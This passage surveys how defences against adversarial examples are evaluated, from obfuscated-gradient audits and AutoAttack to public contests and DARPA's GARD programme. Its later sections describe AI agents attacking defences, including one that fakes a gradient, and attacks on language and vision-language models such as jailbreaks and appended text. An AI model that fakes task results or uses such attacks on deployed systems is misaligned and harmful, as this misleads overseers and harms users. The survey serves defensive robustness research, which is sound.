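The defence in the second row combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy at the same budget, so the encoding made the network less robust. Its designers had trained the network against an attack that worked poorly with the encoding, and it learned to resist only that attack.

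The partial success was against Defense-GAN, a method for cleaning images of handwritten digits, where the attack worked on 45% of images. The two defences that did not obscure their gradients were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a close relative of it. The auditors could not reduce the robustness of either below the claimed level.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of an obscured gradient:

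- A one-step attack does better than an attack of many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

In each case a weaker attacker does as well as a stronger one or better, so the stronger attack must have gone wrong. The thermometer paper's own results showed the second sign. Images made against another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the paper's white-box attack left it at 80%. Researchers soon began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list does not cover every case, a limit Athalye and colleagues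 had mentioned themselves.

### Adaptive attacks and the audit of 2020

The main lesson researchers drew was to test defences with adaptive attacks. In these, the attacker starts once the defence is complete, knows how it works, and accepts no limits except those in the defence's stated claim. A cap on computing time is not a legitimate limit, so a network that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

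In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that the share of defence papers with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which had passed such tests, and got past every one. For most of the thirteen, accuracy fell to that of an undefended or otherwise comparable baseline network, so the defence gave no benefit. All but one of the design teams replied, and those that did accepted that the attacks worked.

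Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen does not show how often defences fail in general. They did, however, report on every defence they had chosen, and they needed no new technique to break them. The designers had often tested a defence with an attack built to defeat an earlier one, without asking what kind of attack the new defence required.

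Building an adaptive attack is more like debugging than running a test. For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read its paper and code, guessed where it might be weak, wrote a loss function to target that weakness, ran the attack, and used its failures to form the next guess. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. When a defence had many parts, usually only one or two made it harder to break, so the attack could concentrate on those.

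Much of the effort in attacking a defence went into choosing the loss to maximise. A loss that is easy to increase is still useless if maximising it doesn't produce a wrong answer. Against a system that detects altered images, for example, attackers often did better by making the network's internal activations match those of a real image from another class, instead of pushing towards a wrong label. Where the gradient wasn't useful, a black-box attack sometimes worked better, even though the attacker had the network's weights.

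The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image changes which activations survive, so the output jumps abruptly and, as the designers intended, the gradient gives little information about where the errors are.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences.

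### AutoAttack, a fixed minimum

A few weeks later came a partial answer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with settings that nobody has to tune. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four:

- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss.
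- Auto-PGD with a new loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses no gradients.

Ordinary PGD can fail if its step size is badly chosen, so Auto-PGD adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

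The new loss deals with the problem that had protected defensive distillation. With $z_y$ the logit of the true class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ the largest and third-largest logits, its untargeted form is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

If the true class has a logit of 9 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −(9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or −0.75. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss unchanged. The loss turns positive only when the network gives a wrong answer.

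Oversized logits were still a problem in 2020. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under the full set of attacks. Almost every entry in its gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective. The network's designers had reported 43.17%, so they had evidently used a better attack than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Another network kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack in the set and 0% under the second.

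Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. For all but one, it measured lower accuracy under attack than the published figure, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, its result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, even though the original test had used 180 restarts. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, while several later defences that had been reported as more robust scored well below it.

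Carlini helped break distillation and took part in both audits. Croce and Hein, who were outside that group, provided an independent check by reaching a similar conclusion with AutoAttack, a procedure that depended little on the attacker's ingenuity. They describe it as a minimum test, because it can show that a defence is broken but may miss weaknesses that an attack designed for that defence would exploit.

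### What RobustBench leaves out

The RobustBench ranking uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and its organisers exclude defences that the test can't evaluate reliably. An entry must have generally non-zero gradients, must give the same output every time for the same image, and must not run its own optimisation while classifying. In the organisers' experience, defences that break these rules and have no proof of robustness mostly make gradient attacks harder without removing the errors.

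AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even when a defence follows the rules, as it did with k-winners-take-all. The defence's designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, with much of the drop coming from the black-box Square Attack, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%. The software now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The organisers also invite outsiders to attack the listed networks and publish any lower figure they find.

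These rules mean that the ranking covers only part of the field. DiffPure's diffusion-based cleaning and the noisy, multi-resolution network of 2024 both involve randomness, so their absence from the top of the list does not show how robust they are. The organisers admit that the rules may bias the ranking and promise to relax them once a reliable test exists.

Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to random defences by averaging 20 gradients at each step and dropping FAB, whose images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. In all nine tests, accuracy under attack was below the published figure, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 points. For one network it fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. But Tramèr and colleagues showed that averaging is not always enough. Even the definition of accuracy under attack is unsettled for random defences, because the figure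 depends on how many tries the attacker gets, as it did for DiffPure. Networks that adjust themselves to each image are difficult to test for a different reason, which is that the attacker has to compute gradients through the adjustment. Testing such defences still requires an attack built by hand.

### Whether the path of an attack reveals more

A multi-step attack produces more information than a final count of errors. In August 2026, Durgule recorded how the loss, the gradient and the answers of two small networks changed over 20 steps of PGD on clothing images. One network was adversarially trained at a budget of 0.1 of the brightness range and the other at 0.2. When attacked at 0.2, the first kept 8.35% accuracy and the second 68.24%. Yet the average loss during the attack was similar for both, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that a smooth, slowly rising loss is no evidence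 of robustness, and that the step at which the network first gives a wrong answer is a better guide.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the published paths come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks were almost equally robust (72.98% and 75.26%) and similar losses would be expected. The time of failure also does little to distinguish them, since about 85% and 89% of the images they initially classified correctly survived the whole attack, even with three restarts. The gradients are more useful, because they show that steadiness was not a reliable sign of either strength or weakness in these networks. At the start of the attack, successive gradients pointed in much the same direction on the first network (a cosine similarity of 0.758, where 1 means identical directions) and in quite different directions on the second (0.198), despite the networks' nearly equal accuracy.

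### Giving the job to AI agents

If adaptive attacks need an expert's time, an AI agent might be able to do the work instead. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this. The researchers searched about 612,000 papers, found 211 suitably varied defences with public code, and tried to run them. Most would not run after a few hours' work, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The researchers added 24 defences from an online course, each a published idea rewritten as a short, clean exercise.

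For each defence, the agent gets the code and 1,000 images and has to return altered images within the budget, which is 8/255 for photographs. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its original level. General-purpose coding agents defeated none of the defences, so the researchers built one that first runs the defence, then obtains gradients from it, then tries a single gradient step, and finally tries many.

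| Model | Exercises defeated (of 24) | Research code defeated (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 11 |

The paper is inconsistent about the first model, and in one place credits it with defeating nine research defences. The ideas behind the exercises came from the same literature, so the gap must come largely from the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running, obtained gradients from 22, and made a single gradient step work on 13. No model defeated any of the 16 that used an early version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. Giving the agent the paper describing the defence did not help.

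The agents also ran into gradient masking. In one case, an agent wrote its own gradient for the difficult part of a defence, which just returned the sum of the pixel values. When a gradient existed but did not help the attack, the agents never found the right fix.

These scores date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. Later models are far better at ordinary programming problems such as outdated libraries and badly documented code. Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could automate finding out why a gradient is misleading. A high score on the research code would be good evidence against that view, but only if the defences had no published attacks. Some defences in the collection already have them, and a newer model may reproduce those attacks from its training data.

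### A harder problem than images

Despite these failures, image defences are relatively simple to test. Researchers can agree on a limit for changes to the image, compute a gradient and count the wrong labels. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on attacks against language models lacks these advantages, and that even the simpler problem hasn't been solved. "Harmful" output has no formal definition, and any text may count as an attack. Text is also made of separate units that can't be changed slightly, so gradients help much less, and people still found better attacks than automatic searches did. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but that model can be wrong or can itself be attacked. Companies also change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat the test.

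Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their own argument. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always this hard. Another is that language models may be easier to defend in one respect, because a model need only never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must tell cats from guacamole in every picture. They answer that such an explanation can take countless forms, and that an attacker can split the request into harmless-looking questions. A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of the average attempt, but they see little improvement against the best one and doubt that current tests could measure any.

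Part of Rando and colleagues' complaint already applies to images. Jia and colleagues, for example, relied on GPT-4o to judge whether their attacks on commercial vision-language models succeeded. But the attacker still had a fixed budget and could follow gradients through open models. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding, rather than a demonstration of some urgent danger, keep to problems with such limits.

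## The public contests from 2017 on

The audits of 2018 and 2020 showed that designers often test their own defences badly. In a contest, rivals who gain by breaking the defences test them instead. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe the first large contest of this kind in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. They considered it less conclusive than a proof but much closer to a real conflict than a designer's own test. How much a contest reveals depends on what the attackers are allowed to learn about the defences and how the organisers award points.

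### Google Brain's competition of 2017

Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran the competition for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference since renamed NeurIPS. It had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran them. Attackers could not see or query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer.

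Teams practised on 1,000 images, but the final round used 5,000 secret ones. The organisers had collected new photographs that fit ImageNet's classes, so nobody could have trained on them. The final round ran as follows:

1. The organisers split the images into batches of 100 and gave each batch a random L-infinity budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255.
2. Each attack program received a batch and its budget, and had 500 seconds to alter the images.
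3. The organisers clipped any change that exceeded the budget.
4. Every defence classified every altered image, also within 500 seconds per batch.

A defence $d$ earned a point for each correct answer, and its score was the average over all attacks $A$ and all $N$ images:

$$\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big].$$

Here $a(I_k)$ is image $k$ as altered by attack $a$, $y_k$ is its true class, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. Attacks earned points in the same way for their successes, averaged over all defences.

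| Track | Entries | Winning score (%) | Organisers' best baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | 91 | 78.2 | 34.6 |
| Targeted attack | 65 | 40.2 | 20.0 |
| Defence | 107 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, won all three tracks.

The winning defence's score of 95.3% appears from the published totals to be an average over 145 attacks, many of them weak. About half the untargeted attack entries scored below the one-step fast gradient sign method. A defence that withstood 144 attacks and failed on every image from the last one would score 99.3%, although a real attacker would use the attack that worked.

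After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also computed each defence's accuracy against the single attack that lowered it most. The winning defence scored 11.8%. The highest score, 53.6%, came from a defence that had finished 24th. Even that figure overstates the defence's robust accuracy, because different attacks may defeat it on different images.

### Momentum in the winning attack

An attack that takes many gradient steps on one network tends to find a perturbation that suits only that network. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, reduced this problem by keeping a running total of the gradients and following its sign:

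$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values keeps any one step from dominating the running total. The constant μ sets how much of the past total carries over, and the contest entry used μ = 1, which keeps all of it. If the scaled gradients for one pixel value over four steps are 5, −2, 4 and −1, an ordinary iterative attack moves the value up, down, up and down, back to where it began. The running totals are 5, 3, 7 and 6, so the momentum attack moves it up every time.

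The table shows how often perturbations made for Inception v3 at 16/255 fooled that network and three others. The last network's training, known as ensemble adversarial training, used perturbed images made partly against other networks.

| Attack (success in %) | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
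| Ten steps | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

Dong and colleagues suggest that each network has small, unusual regions where it makes errors that other networks don't, and that a steadier direction moves the image past them. They also mention a simpler possibility, that values that keep moving the same way end up farther from where they started. This gives the perturbation a greater L2 length, which may itself help it to transfer. Their tests do not separate the two explanations.

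Averaging the logits of several networks helped further. With six networks and 20 steps, the momentum attack fooled the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 on 23.3% of images, compared with 9.9% without momentum. The untargeted contest entry used eight networks. In the targeted track, the team saw no transfer between networks, so it attacked well-known public ones, evidently expecting that many defenders had built on them. The winning score of 40.2% therefore probably reflects how many teams reused the same networks more than the attack's power over unfamiliar ones.

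Researchers still use both the attack and the contest's images. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds its own technique to the attack and to at least seven methods derived from it. According to *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images, the contest's images are still the field's usual choice of ImageNet-like dataset, although some carry watermarks or look edited.

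### The winning denoiser, and how it failed

TSAIL's defence cleaned each image before classifying it. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained a network to predict the perturbation and subtract it, so that the cleaned image $\hat{x}$ would match the original $x$ pixel by pixel. Under attacks made for Inception v3 at 4/255, this raised accuracy only from 14.5% to 20.0%. The leftover perturbation was faint, but it grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until it was almost as disruptive as the original perturbation.

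They therefore trained the denoiser to match the classifier's internal activations instead of the pixels:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1,$$

where $f_l$ gives the activations at layer $l$. The classifier stays fixed, and only the denoiser learns. The contest entry used the last convolutional layer. In the researchers' own tests, this kind of denoiser kept 73.7% accuracy under the same attacks, close to its 76.1% on unaltered images. A version that matched the logits did about as well, although its "cleaned" images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. Part of what it did was to add a perturbation of its own that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer.

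Liao and colleagues called some of their tests white-box, but acknowledged in a footnote that the attacks were "oblivious", meaning that the attacker did not know about the denoiser. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked the denoiser and the classifier together. Ordinary PGD was enough because the denoiser neither blocks gradients nor makes random choices. At 4/255, the smallest budget in the contest, accuracy fell to 0% and every targeted attack succeeded.

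In the contest, the denoiser did well against attacks whose makers had never seen it. The attackers had practised on public networks, so an unfamiliar defence had an advantage, which the denoiser lost once the team released its code. Athalye and Carlini published their result about six months after the final round. A win under such rules shows that a defence worked against that year's opponents, but it is very little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who has studied it.

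### Fixed networks that anyone may attack

Mądry and colleagues instead offered one defence for everyone to attack, in support of their claim that secure networks were within reach. MadryLab's *MNIST Challenge* (2017) used an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits and let attackers change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. Entrants received the training code and the network's design but not its weights. The group published a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights so that people could later check that nobody had swapped the network. Each entry contained altered versions of all 10,000 test digits, and the most damaging entry topped the leaderboard.

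The best black-box entry reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. The group released the weights in October 2017 and then kept a leaderboard for white-box attacks until May 2022. At the start, PGD with 100 steps and 50 random restarts reduced accuracy to 89.62%. The best attack submitted, in August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%.

Nearly four years of public attempts, with the weights available to everyone, lowered the figure by only 1.6 percentage points. This is far better evidence than a tournament win, because attackers could study the network for as long as they liked, but it covers only one network, one norm and very simple images. MadryLab's *CIFAR10 Challenge* (2017) followed the same plan with colour photographs, and the group released that network's weights in December 2017.

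### Queries and the smallest change

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, argued that Google Brain's rules had made defence too easy because attackers could not tailor their attacks to a particular defence. In their own contest, at NeurIPS 2018, an attack could query each defence up to 1,000 times per image but received only the label. The images were 64 by 64 pixels, in 200 classes. Defences had to give the same answer each time for the same image and could not store earlier queries.

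There was no fixed budget. Attackers tried to make the smallest L2 change that produced an error, and defenders tried to force that change to be large. The score of a defence $m$ was

$$\operatorname*{median}_{s}\ \min_{a \in A_5}\ \big\|s - \hat{s}_a\big\|_2,$$

where $s$ is an original image, $\hat{s}_a$ is the version that attack $a$ made against $m$, and $A_5$ is the set of the five best attacks. If those attacks needed changes of 3.0, 2.5, 4.1, 0.9 and 3.3 on some image, only the 0.9 counted. Weak attacks could no longer inflate a defence's score, as they had in 2017. But the median has a gap of its own, because a defence could fail under the faintest change on almost half the images without losing anything.

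The organisers planned to update the top five regularly during the contest so that each side could respond to the other. On the leaderboard page, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018), the two best attacks scored 1.600 and 1.639, well ahead of the third at 2.124.

TRADES, the variant of adversarial training, won the defence track against about 2,000 submissions. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that the average perturbation needed to fool it was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the attack that came second in the targeted track, reports that most of the winning defences used variations of ensemble adversarial training and that denoisers were "notably absent". Their absence is consistent with what happened to TSAIL's denoiser, though nobody seems to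 have tested whether the new rules caused it.

A thousand queries is still a small allowance. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues typically needed millions, though it was run on larger images and had to produce a specific wrong label. Surviving this contest therefore did not show that a defence could withstand an attacker who made many more queries.

### Whether small changes are the right rule

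All these contests gave the attacker a photograph and rewarded or required small changes to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers rarely face such a restriction. They classified attackers by what the altered input has to preserve, and looked for a realistic case of each type.

| Constraint on the attacker | Realistic case |
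|---|---|
| People must not be able to tell the input from the original | None found |
| The content of a given image or video must survive | Illegal stream of a boxing match that has to evade a copyright filter |
| The input must not arouse suspicion | Disguise that has to pass both a face-recognition camera and guards |
| The input must carry some message or function | Advertisement sent as an image to evade a spam filter |
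| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People watching an illegal stream don't mind an odd border or a cropped edge, so the streamer has no reason to keep the change small. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a fainter change can help an attacker, for example by making the attack easier to deny. But an attacker who can't make a faint change will use a visible one.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences lower clean accuracy and so make this attack easier. When they altered the background around handwritten digits without limit, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' defence fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, usually within about six tries, and required no knowledge of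 the network.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument and said so in the paper. He argued that ordinary test images do not represent conditions in which an attacker is present, and that an error matters more than its rarity suggests if someone can find it and repeat it at will. In his view, how much clean accuracy to give up should depend on how often attacks occur. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a robust network was preferable to an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from an attacker of the specified kind.

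The paper also notes that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant small-norm perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems, but so far it had not. The toy problem is still useful for rejecting defences. A classifier that fails at 4/255 will also fail against an attacker who may change an image in any way, because that attacker can make the same small changes. Passing the test, as the digit network did, is much weaker evidence of security.

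### Bird or bicycle

Two months later, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), with Goodfellow again a co-author, proposed a contest with no limit on how much an attacker could change an image. A defence had to answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". To stop it from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. Attackers would get the defence's code and weights and could submit any image, whether or not it started from a photograph, but human judges had to agree unanimously on what it showed. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that a single confident "bird" for an image that every judge called a bicycle would break the defence.

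The contest was to have no end date. Every few weeks, a review board would choose promising defences and offer a small prize for breaking each one. The organisers would publish each week's attacks, and every new defence would have to withstand all earlier attacks. The first defence to survive 90 days of study and attack would win half of the total prize pool.

Nobody claimed that prize, because the contest itself seems never to have opened. Google Brain first ran a warm-up in which defences faced three fixed attacks and could each abstain on a fifth of the images. The table shows the percentage of the remaining images that each of three entries classified correctly.

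| Entry | Unaltered | Rotated and shifted | Small L-infinity changes | Small L2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet, September 2018 | 100.0 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| TRADES, January 2019 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The project page, Google Brain's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), still lists the last entry as under review and the full contest as in preparation. The proposal left the size of the prize to be decided later, and there is no sign that the organisers ever set it. Qin and Uesato's defence might not have won, despite its perfect score. Brown and colleagues had expected some entries to be tuned to the three fixed attacks and fail against others, so they planned the second stage.

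### Later contests

Most later contests kept some form of the earlier rules. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes a successor to Google Brain's competition with the same three tracks, range of perturbation budgets and 500-second limit. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a contest that dropped the small-norm limit for attacks on photographs. Another contest that year gave attackers full access to published defences, starting with 15 networks, but it ranked the attacks and did not seek a better defence.

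A face-recognition contest in 2025 had no competing attackers. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, asked teams either to detect altered faces or to recognise people despite the changes. They supplied training images made with ten attacks and tested the entries on four, three of which were new to the teams. Two of the new ones, a grid of black lines and a crude corruption of pixel values, were not optimised against any model. The results can show whether a defence copes with unfamiliar damage, but not how it fares against someone trying to defeat it.

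The 2026 contest at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, moved to vision-language models that answer questions about driving. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, describe 54 teams attacking scenes of six camera images each. Teams could alter the images and add text after each question. An answer earned

$$(100 - G)\,\bar{S}\,0.99^{x}$$

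points, where $G$ is another language model's rating of its correctness, $\bar{S}$ is the average similarity between the original and altered images, from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the number of characters added. Adding 69 characters halves the score, so several leading teams left the questions alone. The contest set no limit on the change to any pixel, and the similarity measure compared the images' overall representations. The winners blurred parts of the scene and wrote visible characters across the pictures.

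In the first phase, teams attacked one known model. In the second, half of the score came from a model that the organisers kept hidden. The team that led the first phase, with 56.81 points, finished fifth, and the team in 18th place rose to second. Success against the known model evidently did not predict the final ranking well, though some of the movement came from teams changing their methods between phases.

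The winning score rose to 76.63. The formula also gives attackers credit for questions that a model would have answered wrongly without any attack, so the higher score does not mean that the hidden model was less robust.

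## How DARPA's GARD programme was designed

For GARD, DARPA paid some teams to build defences and others to test them, over a planned four years. The public contests, by contrast, depended on whoever chose to enter.

DARPA funds research but does none itself. Bruce Draper, a manager of GARD, said in *Episode 6* of an Open Source Initiative podcast that the US government founded the agency after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, because it did not want new technology to surprise it again. In September 2018 DARPA announced that it would invest more than $2 billion over several years in new and existing AI programmes. *AI Next Campaign* lists "Adversarial AI" as one of five areas that the money would cover, so the total does not show GARD's own budget.

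### Why DARPA acted

According to MeriTalk, DARPA posted a notice on 24 January 2019 describing an arms race that defenders were losing. DARPA wrote that the field "now appears increasingly pessimistic" because effective defences might be much harder to design than new attacks. It repeated the sentence in its full solicitation of 12 February, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*. The pessimism was reasonable, since a year earlier Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had audited nine new defences and got past seven of them.

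DARPA concluded that designers had built each defence against particular attacks, without a general theory of why networks fail. It considered adversarial training promising but slow, and objected that the method protected a network only against perturbations measured in the norm chosen beforehand.

Hava Siegelmann, GARD's first manager, said in DARPA's announcement *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that "we've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities". The announcement's main example was the altered stop sign, which it said had tricked a self-driving car's software, although Eykholt and colleagues had used it to attack only a small classifier of their own.

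DARPA was trying mainly to prevent future attacks. About two years into the programme, Draper told Federal News Network that there were few known attacks and that most were mischief. In Communications of the ACM, Draper said that nothing had yet happened to cause nightmares and added, "We're trying to head that off." Draper also thought that technology companies had done little about the problem because most of their AI products were not safety-critical. A car that misses a stop sign might hurt someone, unlike a bad film recommendation.

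### Aims and division of work

GARD had three aims:

- Develop a theory of what makes machine-learning systems vulnerable and how far anyone can defend them.
- Build defences that work against broad classes of attack.
- Build a testbed that shows which defence works best in a given situation with given resources.

DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. The first covered theory and defences, and DARPA expected to fund several teams. The second covered the testbed, with a single award. An organisation could bid for both but could not win both, because DARPA wanted objective tests and no conflicts of interest. The audits had shown that designers judged their own defences poorly.

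A third party, the government evaluator, would devise the test scenarios and run the evaluations. The testbed team would supply the software, the attacks and the baseline defences. Defence teams could suggest scenarios, and DARPA promised them ample notice before each evaluation. By the programme's midpoint, 13 organisations were taking part.

Every defence team had to work on still images and on either audio or video. DARPA wanted the image datasets to be at least as large as ImageNet, because it thought much earlier work had used data too simple to test a defence properly. Teams could defend against attacks at the moment of classification, poisoned training data, or both. They also had to report how much computation their defences needed. DARPA encouraged them to borrow ideas from biology, such as the immune system's memory of past infections, but warned that resemblance to biology was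 not evidence of robustness.

### Three phases

The programme was to last 48 months, and its difficulty would increase in three phases.

| Phase | Length | Inputs and defences | Stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | One sensor at a time | – |
| 2 | 18 months | Several sensors of one kind, such as multiple cameras | Black-box attacks, combinations of attacks |
| 3 | 18 months | Mixed sensors, such as video with sound, and defences that adapt or collect more data | White-box attacks |

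Each phase would include at least one test in the physical world. The other tests would use digital files or simulations. From phase 2, the images could also include depth or infrared channels.

The order of the attacks is odd, since researchers usually start with the white-box case. Under this plan, a team could work on a defence for two and a half years before its evaluation explicitly included white-box attacks, and only then discover that the defence merely hid the model's gradients.

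DARPA planned two evaluations a year, a main one near the end of each phase and less formal ones in between. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* lists a version of the testbed software labelled "for Eval 8". Two evaluations a year for four years makes eight, which suggests that the programme kept roughly to this schedule.

### What was out of scope

DARPA described GARD as basic research into machine learning under general conditions. It excluded attacks on military or other government systems and any extension of the work to military datasets. The scenarios were not to imitate any working military system.

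GARD's testers chose tasks with obvious military counterparts. *Scenarios*, part of the documentation for the Armory testbed software, describes a classifier for overhead photographs that works with little or no human supervision. An attacker might want to hide a scene from it or draw attention to an uninteresting one. The photographs came from RESISC-45, a public collection of 45 kinds of scene. Using public photographs made the work easy to share, but the results could not show how well a defence would protect a military sensor or a classifier trained on secret data.

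DARPA also excluded theft of training data, ordinary cybersecurity and robustness to random noise. It left out noise because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. Detecting attacks could be part of a defence but not the whole of it. According to Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense*, DARPA had suggested game theory and AI strategy as possible sources of ideas in its January notice. By February it had excluded both, though teams could still use such methods if they showed that the methods were relevant.

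### The two scores

DARPA measured success with four accuracies:

- $N$ is the accuracy with no attack and no defence.
- $P$ is the accuracy under attack with no defence.
- $B$ is the accuracy under attack with an existing, baseline defence.
- $M$ is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the new defence's gain with the baseline's:

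$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}, \qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}.$$

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images, and an attack reduces this to 10%. A baseline defence raises accuracy under attack to 40%, and a new one raises it to 60%. The attack lowers accuracy by 80 points and the new defence restores 50 of them, so DFOM is 50/80, or 0.625. The baseline restores 30, so DIBD is 50/30, or about 1.67.

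The table gives DARPA's goals. The last column shows the accuracy $M$ that a defence would have to exceed in this example to meet both image goals.

| Phase | Images: DFOM / DIBD | Sound and video: DFOM / DIBD | $M$ in the example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 49 |
| 2 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.7 / 10 | 70 |
| 3 | 0.95 / 3 | 0.95 / 100 | 100 |

The new defence passes phase 1 but misses both goals of phase 2. No defence could pass phase 3, which requires an accuracy above 100%.

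A strong baseline limits how high any defence can score on DIBD, which is the new defence's DFOM divided by the baseline's. A defence that restores all the lost accuracy has a DFOM of 1, so its DIBD can exceed 3 only if the baseline restored less than a third of the loss. For sound and video, the phase 3 goal of 100 can be met only if the baseline restored less than 1%. DARPA presumably set those goals so high because it expected the existing defences for sound and video to be almost useless.

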